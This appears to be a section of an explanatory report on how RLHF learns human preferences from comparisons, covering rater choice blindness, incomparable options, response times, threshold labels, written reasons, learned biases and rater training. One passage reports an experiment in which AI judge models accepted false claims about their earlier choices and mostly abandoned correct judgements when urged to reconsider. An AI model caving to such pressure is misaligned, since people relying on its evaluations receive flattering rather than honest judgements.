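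The written reasons help distinguish poor memory from having no preference. Wu used AI models to classify what each reason referred to and checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
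| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In the second row, participants didn't report the swap but still remembered what they had liked about their own choice. In the first two rows together, 43.5 per cent of trials, the original choice still had some effect on what participants said. The clearest cases of invented reasons are the 21 per cent of trials in which participants defended the swapped answer by citing details from it. Reasons like "Good response. I like it" don't show whether the participant invented them.

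Some participants probably noticed the swaps but said nothing. Nine of the 39 who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed the website had a fault, or they may not have wanted to cause trouble. But the questionnaire may have prompted a suspicion they didn't have at the time.

Showing raters the same pair twice would help test whether their preferences are stable, but Wu leaves this to future work. The results would need careful interpretation, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts some inconsistency even when preferences are stable. If the log odds are 1, a rater who judges a pair twice independently makes the same choice only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a rater with no preference.

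Wu reports that his participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close or that tastes varied a lot. The Bradley–Terry model would produce this figure if everyone shared the same values and the two answers in every pair differed in reward by about 0.7. It could also arise if people had strong preferences that differed from one person to another. Swaps may be easier to miss when the pairs are close. In earlier research that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the subject was their own moral views. This fits the idea that people notice more when they already have firm opinions, although most of the swaps still went undetected.

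The experiment is more worrying for developers who ask raters to explain their choices. Wu cites studies in which swaps changed later preferences: people came to favour faces they had only been told they had chosen, and reversing their recorded political views changed how they intended to vote. So explaining a choice can strengthen or even create the preference it describes. The experiment also shows that raters can't be relied on to notice when software records their label wrongly.

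AI judges have these problems too. Wu told fifteen language models, none of them among the leading models of 2026, that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in between 4 and 33 per cent. The models could still read their earlier reply, which made the error easy to spot. When that reply contained a choice without reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim in 52 per cent of trials instead of 1.5. In a separate test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider. The thirteen models tested without a procedural error gave in at a median rate of 91 per cent.

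### Choosing between options that a person can't rank

Sometimes a person has clear values that don't settle which option is better. One answer to a patient's question may be more honest and another kinder, and a rater may have no fixed view of how much honesty to give up for kindness. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that people often neither have nor need a complete ranking of their options. Someone who can take one of five objects and knows which they like best has no reason to rank the other four.

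RLHF interfaces that allow only two responses force the rater to rank the answers anyway. Benavoli and colleagues show that a consistent person will then look as if they make random errors. In their model, the rater values each answer in two ways and combines the values with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing answer x over answer y is approximately

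P(x over y) = Φ( [t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] / [τ × |d₁ − d₂|] )

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's advantages over y on the two values, t is the average weight on the first value, and τ grows with how much that weight varies. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability.

Suppose x is 3 points more honest than y but 2 points less kind. The rater gives honesty and kindness equal weight on average, and the weight on honesty has a standard deviation of 0.1. The rater picks x whenever the weight on honesty is above 0.4, which happens 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose x is instead half a point better on both. The average advantage is still half a point, but the rater picks x every time because no weighting favours y.

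A Bradley–Terry fit would give a difference of about 1.7 in the first case and an unlimited one in the second. The model treats the 16 per cent of choices for y as random error about a single reward, although the rater perceived both answers correctly and applied the same two values throughout. In the earlier equation, β differs between the pairs, but the rater couldn't make it more equal by paying closer attention.

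Xing's work showed that a 50–50 split may mean that two answers are equally good or that raters have missed the difference. It may also mean that the answers are incomparable, each better in its own way. Improving one answer slightly can help to tell these cases apart. If x and y are equally good on both values, making x better by 0.1 on both should lead this rater to choose it every time. If x is 2 points more honest and 2 points less kind, the same improvement raises its share only from 50 to about 60 per cent. However, a rater who overlooks differences might overlook this one too, so the test can't always separate incomparability from inattention.

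Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting raters say that two answers are incomparable, and call current procedures "flawed from the start". That seems too strong when an average trade-off is good enough. If the developer wants a chatbot that gives honesty and kindness equal weight, a forced choice still shows which answer is better under the rater's average weighting. But the developer should not treat the variation in these choices as noise that better raters would remove. Doing so may also make the machine overconfident. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a machine that is certain of a person's values but believes the person makes errors will never defer to that person's decisions.

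An "incomparable" button differs from a tie button, which usually means the answers are about equally good. Adding an "incomparable" button would not remove every ambiguity, since a tired rater could press it to avoid a difficult decision, but it would stop developers from recording a preference the rater doesn't have.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Comparisons are probably better evidence than actions when judging a result is much easier than producing it, as with poems or spacecraft landings. Actions have an advantage when people live with the results and are tempted to flatter themselves in what they say. The table lists the remaining uncertainties in each case.

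| Feature | Inferring values from actions | Asking for a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The observer has to guess what the person was trying to do | The developer can name a criterion, but the rater may interpret it differently or ignore it |
| Options | The person may not have noticed, or had, the options the observer assumes | The developer knows both answers, but the rater may miss something in them |
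| Skill and effort | Poor planning, clumsiness and tiredness can all look like preferences | Choosing takes little skill, but judging the answers may take expertise |
| Consequences | People often live with the result, though they may act on impulse | Paid raters usually don't, so a careless or insincere choice costs them little |
| Setting | Irrelevant numbers and social pressure can change what people do | Wording, order and earlier questions can change what people say |
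| Incomparable options | A person may delay or avoid choosing, which the observer may misread | A forced choice hides the difficulty unless the interface lets raters report it |
| Reasons | The observer has to infer them | The rater can give them, but may invent them |
| Link to values | Needs an assumption about how people act on their values | Needs an assumption about how people report their values |

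The assumption that people who understand a simple question usually answer it honestly is often easier to believe than a full account of how people plan. But it is least reliable on subjects where raters have no settled view, want to look good or don't know their own motives, and a developer can't identify those subjects just by asking the same raters more questions.

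## What further evidence could separate a rater's values from a rater's errors?

Suppose a rater picks a long, confident answer over a short, accurate one. More choices of the same kind won't show whether the rater values confidence or mistakes it for accuracy, but other evidence might. A developer could time the rater, ask for reasons, or test the rater on questions with known answers. Researchers have tried several methods like these, and each removes some ambiguity by adding an assumption. A method therefore helps only if its assumption is easier to justify than the one it replaces.

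### Response times and gaze

People usually make easy choices quickly. If raters split evenly between two answers, the time they took might help show whether the answers were equally good.

Xing tested this idea on the earlier experiment with rotated bars. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when both bars were equally close to the target angle, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing measured the information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only about 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is hundreds of times as much as the choice but still very little, since identifying one of four equally likely sizes takes 2 bits.

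Response times add information even when a rater sees the same comparison repeatedly. The log odds of the rater's choices give only the product of β, the rater's rationality, and the difference in value between the options. In a common psychological account, people gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead. Someone who finds the evidence weak but waits for a lot of it can have the same log odds as someone who finds it strong and decides hastily. The first person takes longer, so response times can help tell them apart.

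Judgements about text may not work this way. Nobody can measure how response time depends on the difference in value between two essays without knowing that difference. The difference between the bars was also always visible, whereas a rater may never notice an error in a fluent answer. The error then can't affect how long the rater takes, and the choice may look like one between two equally good answers. A rater who picks the longer answer at a glance will look like someone who sees a large difference in quality. And a rater may be slow because the texts are long, or because one answer is kinder and the other more honest.

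Gaze data has a similar problem. In the same experiment, looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with about as large a shift towards choosing it as one full step in the true difference. A developer with eye-tracking data could subtract this shift and treat the rest as value, but this could remove part of what raters value. Raters look longer at a long answer because it takes longer to read, and some may discover its merits by reading it.

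Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record decision times already, so developers could study them with little extra effort. The times would probably be most useful for flagging comparisons to recheck.

### Judging each answer against a fixed standard

A rater can also judge an answer on its own, for example by saying whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The two threshold labels that Fang and colleagues use to find an answer's average reward and its spread are of this kind. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that match the rates at which the answer passes the low and the high threshold, then

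spread = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

average = low threshold + spread × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the low one 69 per cent of the time and the high one 50 per cent. Then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so the spread is 2 and the average is 1. In the earlier example, with pass rates of 84 and 50 per cent, the average was the same but the spread was only 1, because raters agreed more.

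The labels also fix the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. If "acceptable" means the same thing for poems and recipes, a developer can say that a certain poem is better as a poem than a certain recipe is as a recipe. Showing one answer at a time would also prevent raters from favoring whichever answer comes first.

On four public datasets with divided raters, Fang and colleagues report better reward models than the alternatives they tested, and better language models after training. However, labels such as "excellent" came from other reward models and AI judges, with thresholds set at fixed percentiles of their scores.

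Human raters would have to share a standard. If a strict rater's thresholds are both 1 point higher than everyone else's, an answer worth 2 will look like it's worth 1. A rater who likes a confident tone can also still give an answer a higher score because of it, as happens in comparisons.

### Written reasons

When a rater teaching a robot to lift cubes always prefers the large red cube to the small blue one, the comparisons don't show whether size or colour matters. To address this, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues attach a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026).

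A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that represents the robot's behaviour. The method then splits the representation of each recording into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. Training pushes the first part to explain the rater's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the second part to add the same amount to both recordings' rewards, so that colour can't explain the choice.

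Hwang and colleagues tested this by swapping the colours of simulated cubes after training. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on two tasks judged 60 per cent of the new pairs correctly, while the stricter version with reasons judged 82 per cent correctly. With camera images as the input, the figures were 17 and 71 per cent. Without images, the stricter version still reached 78 per cent when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. But when the models learned four tasks together, the stricter version did worse at pulling the larger cube, scoring 86 per cent against 91 per cent for the model without reasons.

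The choices in this case were ambiguous only because size and colour always went together. A developer could also have separated them by adding comparisons that included a large blue box. The reasons mainly save the developer from having to think of every such comparison.

The larger difficulty is that a program made all the choices and supplied the reasons, so every reason was true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real people's reasons may be unreliable, and the people who praised the quality of identical stockings gave unreliable ones. If a rater picks an answer for its confident tone but writes "more accurate", this method would train the reward model to represent confident answers as more accurate.

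A rater's stated reason can be evidence of their values even if it isn't why they made the choice. A rater who claims to have chosen the more accurate answer apparently thinks that accuracy ought to count, even if tone made the difference. A developer could therefore use the stated reason to correct the choice. This assumes that the standard people cite is closer to what they value than the standard they apply, which is often plausible, but not when they want to look good.

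### Learning the biases themselves

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and hands it in late. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. But nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one might hope a computer could learn the planner from data.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), who use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do so in simulated mazes. Their planner is a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and returns the actions a person would take. If they know the reward function, they can adjust the network until its actions match the person's. If they know the planner, they can hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function instead.

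They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the reversed pair also uses one planner everywhere. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- They know what the person wants in some tasks. They train the planner on 7,000 of these and then infer the rewards in 1,000 others.
- The person is close to rational. They train the planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent and then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

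Shah and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational person and five biased ones. Of the biased people, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were prone to temptation in different ways. They also simulated a version of each who made random errors. They then measured how much of the highest possible reward an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function.

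| What the method assumes about the person | Average share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Same planner everywhere, known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Same planner everywhere, close to rational | 86.4% |
| Same planner everywhere, nothing else | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. Yet the method in that row predicted behaviour better than the method that started from a rational planner. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72 per cent of the moves in new mazes, while the other method predicted 64 per cent. So a developer who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen the one with the nearly worthless reward function.

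All five methods use a neural network as an approximate planner. For the perfectly rational person, an exact planner reached 98 per cent and the learned ones about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That depends on the person, though. The exact planner also reached at least 96 per cent for four of the biased people, but only about 9 per cent for a Boltzmann-rational one, whose random errors it didn't allow for.

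They recommend a middle way between learning the whole planner and assuming a particular bias, and some later work does this. Chan and colleagues had an observer who knew the type of bias learn only its strength. Chan and colleagues also give an example in which knowing the bias helps the observer infer what a person values. Two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, but an optimistic person heads for the larger one and so reveals which it is. The trust method of Hosseini and colleagues goes further and learns a single number for each rater.

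The main difficulty for RLHF is the assumption that one planner covers every task, which Shah and colleagues themselves call very strong. A student who underestimates how long a paper will take may judge cooking times accurately, and a rater who spots mistakes in code may miss them in a legal argument.

### Testing raters on questions with known answers

A developer can use the same idea to estimate only β, which matters because a wrong β can badly distort what the developer infers. In the main simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the learning system gives a simulated person four known reward functions to act on and collects five pieces of feedback for each. It then picks the β that makes this feedback most likely and uses it to interpret feedback about an unknown reward function. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, this worked about as well as knowing their true β.

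For biased people, the inferred rewards were often much worse than those from a correct model of the bias. One reason, Ghosal and colleagues found, was that the best β for optimistic people varied with the reward function, so an estimate from the known tasks could be wrong for the new one. For short-sighted people, the best β was nearly the same whatever the reward function, so an estimate from one task worked for another.

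A developer could test for rater errors on text by taking a good answer, changing one fact, and asking raters to compare the two versions. Suppose raters pick the original 88 per cent of the time when the error is obvious and 55 per cent of the time when it is subtle. The log odds are about 2 and 0.2, so if both errors are equally harmful, β is a tenth as large for subtle errors as for obvious ones. The developer could then give more weight to small majorities on questions where subtle errors are likely.

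The same method could measure a default, such as favoring a confident tone. If raters prefer the more confident of two answers with the same facts, the log odds of that preference measure the effect of tone. That effect is an error only if the tone has no value in itself. The method works best with planted factual errors, because almost nobody would dispute that the original answer is better.

### Training raters to fit the model

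A developer could change how the raters choose instead of changing the model to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. They wanted participants to compare paths by either partial return or regret, two rules from the earlier treasure example.

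Suppose the car can move one square away from the goal and collect a coin, or one square towards the goal. Someone judging by partial return counts only the points along the path, so they prefer the first move, which scores 0 while the second scores −1. Someone judging by regret also counts the two extra squares the first move leaves between the car and the goal, so they prefer the second, which is 1 point better over the whole trip. Two people who want the same thing from the car can therefore choose differently, and training them to use the same rule would remove the difference.

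In an experiment with 124 participants, one group saw the partial return of each path, a second saw the regret, and a third saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but each group's choices fitted a preference model based on its number better than the third group's choices did (p < 0.01). The rewards learned from their choices also led to nearly perfect driving more often, except with the largest sets of partial-return choices, where the groups did equally well. Developers can't do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

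Raters can be taught the rule, however. In a second experiment, with 10 people in each group, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. Their choices again fitted the rule better than those of an untrained group (p < 0.01). The learned rewards also improved for regret, but those for partial return led to comparatively poor driving, so better conformity to a model doesn't guarantee a better reward.

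Participants trained on the driving game and then judged paths in a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to learn, and the participants trained in it reported more trouble focusing. Changing only the wording of the question had some effect, but it was significant only for some rules in some settings.

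If trained raters keep their own values and apply the taught rule to them, the model correctly describes how they choose, and the developer can use it to infer their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is their aim, but training could also make the raters' choices conform to the model without making the model true. In the experiments, participants learned from the researchers what coins and goals were worth. The results therefore show that people can apply a new rule to a reward function they are given, but not that the training would leave their own values unchanged.

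Training chatbot raters can change their choices without showing whether it corrected an error or hid a value. Suppose a developer trains raters to ignore length. A rater who wants accurate answers but finds long ones impressive may be grateful for the help, because the training corrects an error. A rater who values thoroughness may comply, and the training then hides part of what they value. Both would make the same choices afterwards. If a developer trained raters always to pick the answer with fewer words, their choices would form a perfect ranking but reveal nothing about their values.

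Raters may also adapt without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed a system would learn from their answers sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. These choices might reflect what people want from an AI system better than their ordinary choices do, or they might reflect what people think they ought to want.

The difference between partial return and regret matters less for today's chatbots, because raters mostly judge single answers, where the two rules are largely the same. It will probably matter more when raters judge long tasks that an AI system has only partly finished.

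### Labelling examples of bias

Armstrong has suggested supplying some of the missing assumptions directly, as labelled examples. One might be that the effect of a random number on what people will pay is a bias. Others might be that people are at least weakly rational, or that they often fail to think of options they have never seen. An AI system would then form its own categories of preferences, beliefs and biases, and sort new cases into them. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about his wider research agenda, describes a similar approach, in which the AI system does most of the inferring but people have to supply the right assumptions and definitions.

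In the optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough because biases resemble one another more than they resemble preferences. A system that learns to treat the effects of answer order and irrelevant numbers as biases might then correctly classify the effect of a typeface as a bias too.

In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences do not form separate groups. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control have little in common with one another or with the effect of a random number, and some biases are more like preferences than like other biases. A system that has learned that surface features are irrelevant might then classify a grieving person's preference for a gently worded answer as an error. More labels would help, but people would have to label the difficult cases one by one, and they disagree most about those.

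Armstrong's later work is relevant to this step. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how an AI system could sensibly extend a concept to unfamiliar situations, such as deciding whether a picture of some novel combination of sausage and bread shows a hot dog. Extending "bias" from typefaces to gentle wording is harder, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a preference for gentle wording is a bias.

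The optimistic scenario is probably more realistic for familiar examples of bias now than when Armstrong made his proposal, because large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about bias. But a model that learns from this writing which influences people usually call biases also learns people's disagreements and blind spots.

One reply to Armstrong is to compare what people do with what they approve of, which would reduce the number of labels needed. For example, people often act more impatiently than their stated preferences suggest. If the same values lie behind both, the difference must come from bias. This assumes that values change less than biases between acting and approving, and it can't reveal a bias that affects both equally. Someone must also decide whether the error is in the action or the approval.

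### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Ambiguity it can remove | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Whether a weak preference reflects a small difference or a hasty choice | Time depends on differences in value in a known way |
| Gaze | How much of a choice comes from looking longer at one option | Looking longer causes errors and isn't a sign of value |
| Fixed thresholds | The scale and zero point of the reward | Raters apply the same standard to every answer |
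| Written reasons | Which of several features that occur together led to the choice | The reasons are true |
| Learning the planner from known rewards | Which biases affect the person's behaviour | The known rewards are right and the biases are the same in other tasks |
| Learning the planner from a rational start | Which biases affect the behaviour, and whether to reverse the rewards | The person is close to rational and has the same biases in every task |
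| Estimating β from known answers | How reliably raters respond to a given difference | Raters adopt the given criterion and are equally reliable elsewhere |
| Training raters | Which rule raters use to turn values into choices | Training changes the rule but not the values |
| Labelled examples of bias | Which influences count as errors | The labels are right and extend correctly to new cases |

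A developer can partly test some of these assumptions by planting errors in two subjects to see whether raters are equally reliable in both, and by having raters repeat judgements to see whether they keep to one standard. But these tests need questions on which people already agree. A rater who catches every planted mistake in arithmetic may still be swayed by flattery in advice about a marriage, and to measure that, the developer would first have to know which advice was better.
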